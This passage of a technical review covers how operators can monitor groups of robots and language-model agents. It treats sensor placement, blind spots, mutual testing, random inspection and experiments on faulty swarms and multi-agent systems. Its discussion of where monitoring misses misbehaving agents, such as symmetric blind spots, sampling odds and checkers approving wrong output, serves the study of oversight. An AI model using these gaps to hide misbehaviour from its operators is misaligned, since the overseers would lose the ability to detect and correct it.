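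*Latent resonances in oscillator networks* (2026) describes a procedure that gives an upper limit on what one sensor can reveal. It starts with two cells, one containing the measured member and the other containing everyone else. It then splits any cell whose members have different numbers of neighbours in some other cell, and repeats this until no cell needs splitting. The rank cannot exceed the final number of cells, according to a bound in *A Tight Lower Bound on the Controllability of Networks with Multiple Leaders* (2012). When the hub is the measured member, the procedure stops at once with two cells, the hub and the workers.

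The true rank can be lower than this limit. In a line of six with a sensor on the second member, the procedure ends with six cells of one member each, which suggests that the sensor might reveal everything. But suppose that the first and sixth members are one unit too high, the third and fourth are one unit too low, and the other two are correct. The errors shrink at the same pace and always cancel at the second member, so its value never moves. (Rahmani and colleagues state that a leader anywhere in a line with an even number of members can steer the whole line. This case contradicts them.)

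Parlangeli and Notarstefano found the exact rule for where sensors work on a line, which depends on the odd prime factors of the number of members. A single sensor can observe the whole line from any position only if that number is a power of two. In a line of 15, sensors on members 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 all miss the same repeating pattern, so an operator can measure an evenly spaced third of the group and still not observe all of it, while one sensor at either end is enough. On a ring, one sensor is never enough, but two on adjacent members always are.

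A blind spot matters only if it hides something the operator wants to know. *Structured networks and coarse-grained descriptions* (2018) shows that cell averages follow the same kind of averaging rule on a smaller network with one node per cell. By measuring only the hub, an operator can therefore work out the workers' average temperature, but not which worker has a broken thermometer.

### Systems in which few sensors are enough

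Many systems need far fewer sensors than they have members. In *Observability of complex systems* (2013), Liu, Slotine and Barabási developed a method for placing them that requires only a map of which variables affect which. They draw an arrow from one variable to another if the second appears in the first one's equation, because monitoring the first then provides information about the second. Next they find the largest sets in which following the arrows leads from every variable to every other. If no arrow enters a set from outside, monitoring variables outside the set provides no information about it, so the set needs at least one sensor, which can go on any of its variables.

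They tested the method on chemical reaction systems. In a simplified ten-substance model of how cells break down sugar, measuring one end product, pyruvate, was enough to determine the other nine substances. They also generated 1,000 random reaction systems and applied a version of the rank test. In every connected system, the sensors the method chose were sufficient. For the full metabolic networks of a gut bacterium, yeast and humans, the method selected about 5 to 10 per cent of the substances. Those networks are too large for the rank test, so this figure is a prediction.

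For the hub and its workers, the method selects one sensor because every member affects every other, but nine are needed. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' proof that no system can do with fewer sensors than their method selects. They also say that linear systems generally need more because of symmetries. Chemical reactions have different forms and run at different rates, so symmetries are rare. A swarm of identical robots that run one program and give every neighbour equal weight is much more like the hub example. Whether a few sensors are enough therefore depends largely on how different the members are.

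The method also applies to hierarchies in which influence runs one way. Suppose that an orchestrator gives orders to ten workers who report to nobody. The workers' behaviour depends on the orchestrator, but no other member's behaviour depends on theirs. Each worker is then a set that no arrow enters, so an operator needs sensors on all ten workers but not on the orchestrator. The equivalent in chemistry is an end product that takes part in no further reaction, which Liu and colleagues always measure.

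A map of who affects whom can still mislead when the strength of an effect varies. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* applies the method to the Rössler system, a standard three-variable model of chaos. A sensor on the third variable reveals little about the other two when the third is near zero, because the first variable's effect on it is proportional to the third variable's own value and almost vanishes there. The method misses this and accepts any of the three variables as the sensor, since all three affect one another. *A nonlinear graph-based theory for dynamical network observability* (2018) objects more generally that such methods treat every influence as constant, even though varying influences are one of the main causes of lost observability.

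### What noise does to a small set of sensors

Small differences between members can satisfy the rank condition without helping the operator much. Suppose the two links in the line of three have strengths of 1 and 1.01. The ends are no longer interchangeable, so the rank with a sensor in the middle rises from 2 to 3. But to separate the ends, the operator has to divide by the 0.01 difference, which multiplies any error by about 100. An error of 0.1 in the operator's estimate of how fast the rate is changing becomes an error of about 10 in the estimate for each end.

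The observability Gramian measures this sensitivity. For a system whose values die away over time, it is the matrix

W = ∫ e^(Aᵀt) CᵀC e^(At) dt, taken from time zero onwards,

where the superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. For any starting state x₀, the number x₀ᵀWx₀ is the total squared signal that the state ever produces at the sensors. The smallest eigenvalue of W is the signal from the least visible state of size one. If it is zero, that state is invisible and the rank condition fails. If it is small but positive, the system passes the rank test, but the signal may be lost in the noise. With independent sensor errors of variance one, the variance of the estimate in that direction is one divided by the eigenvalue.

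For example, in a chain of ten members, each member passes half its value to the next at every step and keeps nothing. A sensor on the last member eventually receives part of every starting value, so the rank is ten. But the first member's value halves nine times on the way, so it arrives at 1/512 of its original size. If the sensor is accurate to 0.1 degrees, the estimate of the first member's starting value is accurate only to about 51 degrees. Adding a second sensor on the fifth member reduces this error to about 1.6 degrees.

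In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) use a similar chain and prove a general bound. They mainly study the energy needed to steer a network and extend the results to observation. The table applies their bound to a network of 100 members with symmetric links, in which every pattern of values shrinks by at least 10 per cent at each step.

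| Sensors | Worst-case error, as a multiple of the sensor error |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 15,000 |
| 2 | at least 76 |
| 5 | at least 3.2 |
| 10 | at least 1.1 |

These are floors for the best possible placement, and a real placement may do much worse. The limit depends on the number of members per sensor, so a larger group needs proportionally more sensors to keep the same accuracy. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015), which Liu, Slotine and Barabási co-wrote, reports that the largest uncertainty falls exponentially as sensors are added. In a group of 100, a handful of sensors may be far too few, while ten may be enough and the other ninety may add little.

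The noise argument is weaker for faults that last. The Gramian describes starting values that fade away, but a member with a stuck thermometer keeps sending the wrong value, so an operator can average many readings. In the chain with one sensor, reducing the error for the first member to 0.1 degrees would take about 260,000 readings. That is practical for a fast electronic sensor but not for a daily report. Averaging can't help tell interchangeable members apart, because their differences produce no signal.

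In *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks*, Summers and Lygeros (2013) suggest choosing, from the available positions, the sensors that score best on a continuous measure of observability, instead of looking for the smallest set that passes the rank test. The easiest score to optimise is the trace of the Gramian, but because it adds up the signal over all directions, a high total can leave some states nearly invisible. Pasqualetti and colleagues found a similar problem in steering, where the equivalent score often selects members that perform poorly in the worst case.

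Some other scores have diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor adds less when there are already many. An operator with a fixed number of sensors can then place them one at a time, always choosing the best remaining position, and reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible score. *Partitioning and Observability in Linear Systems via Submodular Optimization* (2025) uses this property to divide a system into parts and allocate sensors to each. This approach suits a collective of loosely linked teams, with some sensors in every team.

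### What carries over to language-model agents

For language-model agents, the linear theorems are only an analogy. They assume that each member's state is a list of numbers, that known equations govern how it changes, and that the links between members stay fixed. An agent's state includes a long text and the inner workings of a model, the equations are mostly unknown, and an orchestrator may create new agents partway through a task. It would be meaningless to calculate that an orchestrator "reveals two of eleven dimensions" of such a group. Even for robots, the theorems fit imperfectly, because links appear and disappear as the robots move.

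A looser form of the symmetry argument applies even without linear equations. If the reports of ten agents are merged into one summary before they reach the orchestrator, and the summary would be the same whichever agent made a mistake, no analysis of the orchestrator's records can identify that agent. The remedy is to keep the reports separate and label them by sender. A log of ten labelled reports contains far more information than the single number measured at a hub, although a report may be false. Tools that trace messages between agents rely on such labels.

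### Members that test one another

A different approach needs no equations for how members behave. Members test each other, and the operator works out from the results which are faulty. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) set out the standard model in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*. The model is usually dated to 1967, when the paper appeared in a journal. Each test results in a pass or a fail. A working member always gives the right result, while a faulty one may give either, whatever the condition of the member it tests.

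To identify up to t faulty members from one set of test results, a group needs at least 2t + 1 members. Suppose it has only 2t and half are faulty. The working half passes its own members and fails the others. The faulty half may do the reverse, and then the operator cannot tell which half is faulty. With 2t + 1 members, the working ones are a majority. If every member tests every other, at least t + 1 of them form a loop in which each member passes the next. The members of such a loop are either all working or all faulty. Since at most t members are faulty, they must all be working, and the operator can rely on their test results for the rest of the group.

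Each member also needs at least t testers, since otherwise all its testers could be faulty at once. Suppose five members form a ring and each tests the next. If only member 1 is faulty, member 5 fails it, and members 2, 3 and 4 pass their neighbours. These results identify member 1 as faulty. But if there may be two faults, the operator cannot tell whether member 2 works, because only member 1 has tested it and a faulty member's results are unreliable. If every member tests the next two instead, ten tests are enough to identify any two faulty members.

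Repairing members one at a time requires fewer tests in each round. The tests in the ring of five always identify at least one faulty member when there are one or two, so the operator can replace it and test again. For 14 members with up to 6 faults, identifying all the faulty members in one step takes 84 tests, while the step-by-step design takes 24 in each round. The step-by-step design is worthwhile if replacement is quick and the remaining faulty members can do little harm in the meantime.

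Ten members can diagnose up to four faults in this way, although they can reach Byzantine agreement only if at most three are faulty. Diagnosis is easier because one trusted operator reads all the results, so a faulty member cannot send different versions to different readers. It also depends on the generous assumption that a working tester is never wrong. A robot can often check whether its neighbour is moving, and robot swarms have used such mutual checks in experiments. A language-model agent that reviews another agent's reasoning will sometimes miss an error, and if both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors. More than t members can then be faulty without any of them appearing to be.

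Mutual testing lets the operator read test results instead of every member's internal state, but every member must still be tested t times.

### Random inspection

If full coverage costs too much, an operator can inspect a random sample. Suppose that 12 of 1,200 agents misbehave and the operator inspects 60, or 5 per cent. The probability of missing all twelve is

C(1188, 60) / C(1200, 60) ≈ 0.54,

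where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b agents from a. The inspection therefore finds at least one about 46 per cent of the time. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 264 inspections, or 22 per cent of the group. Finding all twelve is much harder, and even a 50 per cent chance takes about 1,133 inspections.

The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognises misbehaviour. If inspectors miss half of the misbehaviour they look at, the chance of finding any in a sample of 60 drops to about 26 per cent.

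Repeated sampling helps to catch agents that keep misbehaving. If the inspector draws a fresh random sample of 60 agents every hour, the chance of having found at least one misbehaving agent passes 95 per cent after five hours, for the same total effort as inspecting 300 agents once. Repeated sampling does not help against an agent that does its damage in a few minutes and then behaves normally, unless the inspector can read records of its earlier actions.

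The sample has to be random. An operator who always inspects the same 60 leaders will never find twelve misbehaving workers by inspection alone, however often they inspect. A sensible compromise is to record the leaders all the time and draw a changing random sample from everyone else.

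## Experiments with robot swarms

Researchers often call robot swarms robust because they have many robots and no central controller, so the others can carry on when one breaks. Bjerknes and Winfield complained that papers rarely test this claim.

Winfield had earlier made a similar claim, though with more support than most. Winfield and Nembrini studied the wireless swarm that finds an object and surrounds it. They concluded that the swarm deserved to be called robust, even though a robot with dead motors could hold it in place, and that its tolerance of failed robots "comes for free", without special effort by the designer.

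They based their conclusions mostly on the rules that each robot follows. For example, they judged a failed object sensor harmless because the swarm's motion depends on the difference between two large groups of robots, and one robot in the wrong group barely changes it. The effect of a crashed control program was harder to predict. The robot would most likely keep driving forward, its default behaviour, and wander off, but they listed anchoring as the worst case.

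The analysis covers failures in under 5 per cent of the swarm, a limit that Winfield and Nembrini drew from simulations and call very conservative. They also ran the algorithms on a small fleet of laboratory robots, which they call an "embodied simulation", to check that the code copes with noisy sensors and motors. None of this work established how long one faulty robot would hold the others back.

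### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield measured the delay in their beacon-seeking swarm, which consists of ten small two-wheeled laboratory robots called e-pucks.

Each e-puck flashes infrared light 80 times a second, and its neighbours use the flashes to estimate where the middle of the swarm is. To keep the swarm together, a robot turns towards that estimated middle once it has gone 2.5 seconds without having to dodge anything.

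This rule also causes the anchoring. A robot that has lost all power stops flashing, but one that has lost only its motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours keep turning back towards it. The swarm can leave only if its drift towards the beacon overcomes this pull.

The researchers made one or two robots fail and timed how long the last robot in the moving group took to get clear. They ran each case ten times.

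| What fails | Mean time to get clear (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a failure that causes no delay | 328 | 174 |
| One robot, completely | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots, completely | 453 | 172 |
| One robot, motors only | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 | not given |

One complete failure added about a minute to the baseline time, which is within the scatter of ten runs. One motor-only failure added about nine minutes, which is too much to attribute to chance. With two motor-only failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. The time of 1,279 seconds is presumably based on those six runs, so it understates the effect of the failures. With two complete failures, the swarm still reached the beacon in every run.

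Motor-only failures also made the swarm lose healthy robots. In one run, the main group got clear of the broken robot after about 700 seconds, but a working robot stayed behind and kept circling it. When two robots had dead motors, as many as three healthy ones stayed behind even in the successful runs. That left as few as five of the original ten robots, the smallest number that can do the task.

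Bjerknes and Winfield calculated the reliability of about 0.5 for a swarm of 40 from the time for one motor-only failure. That figure is an extrapolation and a worst case, because they treated every breakdown as motor-only but used a breakdown rate that covers failures of all kinds. The same calculation with the time for a complete failure gives a reliability of about 0.94. A real swarm's reliability would probably fall between the two, depending on how often motors fail alone, but the researchers had no systematic failure data for e-pucks.

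They argue that a single counterexample refutes the assumption that all swarms are robust. That seems right, but one counterexample doesn't show how common fragile swarms are.

### When spare robots help

Redundancy does much better in foraging, where robots fetch items and bring them back to a base, and each robot can work alone.

In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots that foraged for 15 minutes in an arena ten metres square. The motors or sensors of some robots wore out during the run. In an open arena, where every robot could always locate itself, a swarm of ten with no faults collected a median of 10 items per robot. When the motors failed in six of the ten, the four healthy robots still collected a median of 11 each. The swarm lost only the work of the broken robots, so its total output fell roughly in proportion to their number.

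O'Keeffe then divided the middle of the arena into three corridors with walls and removed the robots' global positioning, so that a robot could move only while a chain of neighbours linked it to the base. A swarm of ten with no faults now collected a median of 4 items per robot. When two of the ten had failing motors, the median for the healthy robots was zero. A robot stuck in a corridor could block the others, and a robot in the chain whose sensing range had shrunk could strand those that depended on it.

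A swarm of 20 handled faults better in the same corridors. When a fifth of its robots had failing motors, the healthy ones still collected a median of 5 items each, the same as with no faults. A larger swarm helps here but hurts the e-pucks, probably because an extra forager can serve as a spare link in the chain, while an extra e-puck makes it take longer to escape from a failed robot.

### Scoring the damage

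Minutes of delay and items per robot are hard to compare between swarms, and even performance can be hard to define. Winfield and Nembrini note that robots often cannot sense when a task is finished, and that a swarm left running after it gathers pucks into a pile may scatter the pile and build another elsewhere.

Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, proposed two scores that work for any swarm with a measurable output. P₀ is the output of N healthy robots. P_F is the output when m of them are faulty but still present. P_S is the output of a smaller healthy swarm, from which someone has removed m robots. The scores are

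Robustness = (P_F − P₀) / P₀ + m / N

Fault tolerance = (P_F − P_S) / P₀

Robustness is positive if the swarm loses a smaller share of its output than of its robots. Fault tolerance is positive if the swarm does better with the faulty robots present than it would without them. A negative fault tolerance means that the faulty robots get in the way, as an anchored e-puck does.

Milner and colleagues tried the scores on a simulated warehouse, where 25 robots deliver items in the order users request them. The table shows how many items the swarm delivered in 500 seconds. With no faults, it delivered 39.

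| Robots affected | Removed | Always signal that they are in the delivery area | Cannot pick up items | Cannot communicate | Cannot deliver items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 12 |

Robots that cannot deliver do by far the most damage. Such a robot can still pick up the next item on the list, which holds up every later delivery. With two of these robots, robustness was −0.54 and fault tolerance was −0.51. With only one, the swarm delivered as much as a healthy swarm, so a test with a single faulty robot would have rated it as robust.

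The other differences are too small to mean much. The healthy swarm delivered 35 items with 23 robots and 36 with 22, which suggests that a gap of one or two items is noise. Milner and colleagues give neither the number of runs nor the spread of results. The second column does not show that a robot sending a false signal improves deliveries.

The robustness score can also overrate a swarm that is too large. In the same warehouse, 100 robots delivered 74 items and 150 robots delivered only 69. If 50 of the 150 dropped out, the output would rise and the robustness score would be 0.41, but only because those 50 had been in the way. The fault tolerance score would be zero, which is fairer. Both scores use only the final total, so, as Milner and colleagues acknowledge, neither measures how long a swarm takes to free itself.

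### A leader that the swarm can replace

A swarm with no leader is hard to design because engineers program the individual robots, and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions. Central control is easier to design, but it makes the group depend on one robot. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both problems with a temporary hierarchy in which any robot can take any position.

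Every robot runs the same program and starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one. When two groups meet, one brain can give up its role and join the other group. Each robot sends sensor information to the robot above it and receives movement instructions from it. The brain sets the goals for the whole group but communicates directly only with the robots just below it. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and continues with the same goals.

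Zhu and colleagues experimented with real drones and e-pucks. They shut down robots one at a time by remote control, including the one acting as the brain, and another robot in the group took over the vacant role. They then placed a new robot in the arena, and the group recruited it to fill the remaining gap.

In five further trials, the swarm moved through a narrowing passage and failed robots had no replacements. The swarm reorganised and continued whenever at least one drone and one ground robot still worked. Losing a drone did more damage than losing a ground robot, because some of the ground robots below the drone in the hierarchy lost contact with the group. The robots are only partly interchangeable, since a ground robot can't do a drone's job.

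Zhu and colleagues tested the largest losses in simulation, with a swarm of 65 robots. Each robot, including the brain, had a one-third chance of failing permanently in one version and a two-thirds chance in the other. Because failures were random, the share of robots lost varied from run to run. In all 50 runs of each version, the robots that still worked and were not stuck formed a new group and returned to low position error.

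One experiment tested a common-cause failure, which is unusual in this field. All 65 simulated robots lost either their vision or communications for up to 30 seconds. The group re-formed every time and left at most three robots behind.

These results are good evidence that a swarm can have a leader without depending on any particular robot. The evidence is strongest for complete failures, because the failed robots in these trials shut down, which ended their connections and made the loss easy to detect. A brain that kept its radio but misread its sensors would presumably go on sending instructions, and the robots below it would follow them. If only its motors failed, it could hold the group in place more firmly than any e-puck could, because the other robots hold their positions relative to the one above them. The swarm can replace such a brain only after detecting that it is faulty.

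A replaceable leader also makes monitoring harder for an operator who hopes to watch only the leader. In one mission, the swarm reaches a wall with two openings and the robots vote on which to use. The first robot to propose the winning opening becomes the new leader, or "brain". An operator receiving telemetry from one fixed robot would then no longer be monitoring the leader, although nothing had failed. The brain also receives condensed information, because robots combine their readings as they pass them up to it.

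The hierarchy also has a size limit. In simulations where the robots only had to form a single group, every run with up to 125 robots succeeded within the time allowed, but about a fifth of the runs with 220 to 250 robots did not.

### Checking oneself and checking neighbours

A robot can look for faults in itself or in its neighbours. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, gave self-checks to a simulated swarm of five robots that dig a tunnel. Each robot records its power consumption separately for digging and for different kinds of driving, since a loaded robot draws more power than an empty one. It detects a fault if the median of the last 50 readings is above a threshold, so a brief spike does not set off an alarm.

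Power consumption is a useful early sign of a fault because a motor clogged with dust first draws more power to maintain its speed, and slows down only when it can draw no more. This lets the robot return for maintenance while it can still drive. O'Keeffe and Millard report that returning early improved the swarm's performance and prevented failures in the cases they tested.

A robot cannot detect some of its own faults without help. For example, it cannot tell how far its own signal carries, so the digging robots ask nearby robots to confirm that they have received the signal. A self-check can also fail along with the robot that runs it. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, warns that a faulty robot may be "unable or unwilling" to identify itself as faulty.

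Checks by neighbours do not rely on the faulty robot's own judgement. O'Keeffe and Millard summarise several designs:

- Christensen and colleagues took their method from fireflies that flash in synchrony. Robots that work flash together, so their neighbours can notice one that has stopped, and another robot then grips it. This suits complete failures. A robot with dead motors might well keep flashing unless it also checked its own motors.
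- Millard compared a robot's behaviour with a simulation of how a healthy robot would behave. This can reveal partial failures, but it requires an accurate simulation.
- Tarapore and colleagues used an immune-inspired method that looks for robots whose behaviour differs from the rest, and tested outlier detection on physical robots. It needs no prior model of healthy behaviour, but it does need most of the swarm to be healthy.

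### How the artificial antibody model works

These earlier tests mostly injected a sudden fault into a few robots while the rest worked perfectly. O'Keeffe's 2024 model deals with gradual wear, which affects every robot and has no clear starting point. It compares robots with one another and uses a memory of past faults.

Each robot records its speed, turning rate and power consumption six times a second. It divides the record into five-second snippets and keeps any snippet that differs enough from those it has already stored. O'Keeffe calls the snippets artificial antibodies, after the proteins the immune system uses to recognise infections.

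Every 50 seconds, the robot compares each stored snippet with the last 50 seconds of its own behaviour and with the same period for the other robots. It then updates a score for the snippet. For motor faults in a swarm of ten, the rule is

change in score = own match × (1 + 0.24 × library match) − 0.3 × (sum of the other robots' matches) − 1.2

A match is a number that grows as two records become more alike and is zero if they differ too much. The library holds snippets that have caused alarms before. If a snippet's score rises above 1, the robot counts as faulty. If the score falls below zero, the robot deletes the snippet.

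Suppose one of a robot's wheels is wearing out, so the robot often drives in a slow curve. A snippet of this curve matches the robot's own recent behaviour with a strength of 2. If no other robot drives like this and the library is empty, the score rises by 0.8 in each round and passes 1 in the second round. If the library contains a similar snippet, with a match of 1.2, the score rises by about 1.4 and the alarm comes 50 seconds earlier. But if all nine other robots drive in the same curve, with a match of 2 each, the change is −4.6 and the robot deletes the snippet, because behaviour shared by most robots counts as normal.

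A separate check of the sensors uses the shortest distance at which a robot can detect a neighbour that cannot detect it.

Each robot scores its own snippets against a standard provided by the other robots, so the method is partly a self-check. It should detect worn motors and sensors, but it could miss a robot that has a broken processor or deliberately sends false records.

### How well it detected wear

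O'Keeffe first had to decide how worn a robot should be before it returns for maintenance. On a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (perfect condition), ten simulated foraging robots collected the most items when each returned at between 0.7 and 0.8. Returning earlier interrupted the work too often. Robots that waited longer worked slowly, and at 0.3 or below some could not get back at all. O'Keeffe set the target at 0.75.

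The model usually detected motor wear later than that. When one robot wore out among nine stable ones, its median condition at detection was between 0.40 and 0.60, depending on the test and the size of the library. The alarm was active for a median of 64 to 86 per cent of the time the robot spent below the target, and the library accounted for much of the improvement. Sudden and complete motor failures were much easier to detect, and the model detected them throughout the run in swarms of every size tested.

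Results were fairly stable once the swarm had five robots, so a robot in a larger swarm needs only a handful of others for comparison. Every robot still has to record its own behaviour, because a fault appears first in the records of the robot that has it.

In the final test all the robots wore out at once, and each returned to base for repair when the model raised an alarm. Swarms of 10 and 20 robots collected between 70 and 97 per cent as many items as the same swarms with ideal fault detection. The abstract describes the comparison as "perfect conditions", but the robots in the comparison swarms also wore out and lost time to repairs. The figures therefore measure the effect of imperfect detection, excluding the effect of wear itself. The lowest figure came from 20 robots with global positioning in the open arena. The best time for repair came earliest in that setting, so late detection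 reduced collection the most.

### False alarms and shared faults

In the tests with one worn robot, the median share of healthy time spent under a false alarm was zero. But one version of the sensor check, with the most developed library, raised at least as many false alarms as true ones in some tests. These false alarms were brief, so they hardly affected the share of time. If a robot drives back to base at the first alarm, even a brief false alarm causes an unnecessary trip.

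False alarms became more common when six or more of the ten robots had worn motors. Most of the swarm then behaved like robots with worn motors, so the worn robots lowered one another's scores and the few healthy robots stood out as unusual. The mutual tests described by Preparata and colleagues require a healthy majority for much the same reason.

A fault that affects the whole swarm may go undetected. O'Keeffe simultaneously reduced the condition of between one and ten robots by a third. The version without a library of stored patterns detected fewer of the motor faults as the share of affected robots grew. The library helped because a stored pattern can match regardless of how many robots show it, but when a majority of robots were affected, most of them still went undetected.

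O'Keeffe points out that this tolerance could be useful if the environment has changed and every robot has adjusted to it. But the model can't distinguish such a change from a defect that all the robots share, so an operator would also need a fixed standard, such as the power thresholds of the digging robots.

Repair also requires the robot to identify the broken part. When an alarm matched an entry in the library, the model identified the worn motor correctly in 79 per cent of cases and wrongly in 12 per cent. The other 9 per cent were false alarms. Many true alarms had no match in the library, so the model could not identify which motor had failed.

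### Repairing robots before they fail

O'Keeffe's 2025 study used the antibody model to compare two responses to an alarm. In the first, the robot drives back to base for repair. In the second, it shuts down where it is, and a new robot starts from the base. Shutting down is a common remedy in swarm research and prevents anchoring, but the stopped robot becomes an obstacle.

The table shows how many more items the swarm collected when worn robots returned to base, compared with shutting them down.

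| Arena and positioning | 5 robots | 10 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, global positioning | +64% | +110% | +137% |
| Open, chain of neighbours | −60% | +109% | +209% |
| Corridors, global positioning | +76% | +65% | +96% |
| Corridors, chain of neighbours | no figure | +950% | +100% |

Shut-down robots blocked corridors, but they also slowed other robots in open space. A working robot that meets a shut-down one has to drive round it and so spends more time nearby, which makes it more likely to wear out there. If it does, the obstacle grows and takes even longer to pass. This is a cascade in which failed robots delay their neighbours instead of overloading them.

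The exception in the table is the five-robot swarm that relied on a chain of neighbours in the open arena. Five robots were too few for this task, and they tended to spread out until they got stuck. A new robot starting from the base could use the chain that the stuck robots had formed, so shutting down and replacing robots worked better.

The 950 per cent gain is measured against a very low baseline. Even a swarm of ten robots with no faults collected only about 4 items per robot in that setting, or 40 in total. Returning to base produced more than ten times as many items as shutting down, so the swarm that used shutdown can hardly have collected more than four.

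Part of the advantage in the other settings comes from the timing of the alarms. The model raised motor alarms at a median condition of 0.63, which suits a robot that still has to drive home. Shutdown works best if robots keep working until their condition falls to between 0.3 and 0.6. O'Keeffe therefore compared the returning robots with a shutdown method that had ideal detection and used its best threshold. In most settings, the two methods performed within 20 per cent of each other. This comparison favours shutdown, since the returning robots still relied on the imperfect model. Even so, it suggests that the choice between repair and shutdown matters less than the first table of gains implies, provided the alarms come at the right time.

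Returning to base also lets the swarm keep its robots, whereas every shutdown uses up another one. A count of items does not measure this advantage.

### What simulations and small arenas cannot show

O'Keeffe had to speed up the wear to fit it into 15 minutes. In the fastest cases, a motor goes from perfect to barely usable in about eight minutes, whereas the field robots in the data Bjerknes and Winfield used averaged eight hours between failures. A trip to base therefore takes up far more of a simulated robot's working life than of a real one's, which probably exaggerates the disadvantage of early repair. On the other hand, the simulated base is only a few metres away, and a robot that reaches it always gets the repair it needs.

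Each robot in the simulations also wears at its own random rate. But dust and debris, which O'Keeffe cites as one of the most common causes of failure in the field, would often affect all the robots in one place together, and comparison with neighbours handles such shared faults poorly.

In a small arena, a group can be close to failing with little loss of output. In the digging simulation, sensor failures had little effect on output until they affected all five robots, at which point the swarm could no longer work out where it was. The tunnel never grew longer than 1.6 metres, so one robot with working sensors was enough to link the others to the entrance. A longer tunnel would need several links, and O'Keeffe and Millard expect that fewer failures would then cause the same damage.

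Laboratories also give researchers a better view of the swarm than an operator would have. The e-pucks had reflective markers, and a tracking system recorded every robot's position throughout each run. This let Bjerknes and Winfield measure when the last robot had got clear and see a healthy robot circling a broken one. In the field, an operator would have to work this out from what the robots transmit. A robot with dead motors might correctly report that its sensors and radio are working normally.

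## Experiments with failing language-model agents

When a robot's motors fail, its neighbours can detect that it has stopped moving. But a language-model agent that fails usually keeps writing fluent text, so other agents notice the failure only if they check its content.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in a group of agents that answers questions about a discussion website. They intercepted a message from the agent that gathers evidence to the agent that verifies it, and removed three required fields. The verifier accepted the message because it was still well formed, and the run failed without the group raising an error.

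The researchers planted almost 16,000 faults in messages between agents. Among the failures with complete records, 21 per cent were silent, meaning that the group carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76 per cent for incomplete messages, 26 per cent for messages with altered content, and close to zero for messages that never arrived. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on how many faults of each kind the researchers planted.

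Errors that nobody planted are often silent too. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, reports that runs with wrong results often finish without any hard error signal. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-agent group on 165 research questions. The group's orchestrator marked 98 answers as usable. A model-based grader compared 30 of these with the reference answers and judged only 12 correct.

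### What goes wrong without planted faults

The most widely used list of natural failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from 150 traces that they and expert annotators read closely. They counted a run as a failure if the group did not achieve the task's objective. To test the labels, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the labels to many more traces, and the full collection has more than 1,600 from seven agent frameworks.

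The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Not asking for clarification; ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 24% | Ending too early; approving wrong output |

Hardly any of these are complete failures. In 9 per cent of cases, an agent checked the work and wrongly approved it, so adding a checker doesn't guarantee that a group will catch its errors.

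The labels are less reliable than a kappa of 0.88 suggests. The annotators for *Repair or Resample?* (2026) used four categories derived from MAST and reached a kappa of only 0.62 on the main category. A label also does not establish what caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that one model repeated steps in 71 per cent of its successful runs and 59 per cent of its failed ones, so repetition may often be a normal part of searching for an answer. Tracing a failure to a particular agent and step is harder still, and researchers have studied it separately.

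*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed failure types. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category and about 81 per cent of the detailed types, but finding 99 per cent took 2,000 runs. These figures give engineers an idea of how many traces to read if they want to list a group's failure modes in advance. The rarest types included agents that agreed too readily and agents that refused to change their minds.

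### One faulty agent in three structures

Natural failures show which problems are common, but researchers need to plant faults to compare how well different groups cope with the same problem. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing groups of two to five agents.

The experiments made agents fail in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrites the agent's instructions so that the agent makes hard-to-notice errors. In the second, the agent works normally, but a program intercepts its messages and replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, were to write short Python functions, solve trick maths questions, translate Chinese sentences and judge which of two texts was better.

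One faulty agent lowered performance by an average of 23.7 points in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. The average drop was 10.5 points in flat groups, whose agents talk back and forth as equals, and 5.5 points in hierarchical groups, where a higher-level agent judges the others' work.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical groups' result to the top agent, which receives several answers to the same question. In one of these groups, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still gets a good answer from the other. The tester at the end of a chain receives only the faulty coder's program. If this explanation is right, the second answer helps at least as much as the hierarchy does. The experiment cannot separate their effects, because each structure is represented by two ready-made groups with different prompts, roles and sizes.

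Performance fell most on writing code, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. The researchers also varied how often the faulty agent's messages contained errors, which gives a kind of degradation curve for code.

| Share of the faulty agent's messages with errors | Average score of the six groups |
|---|---|
| None | 64.7 |
| 20% | 60.6 |
| 40% | 52.9 |
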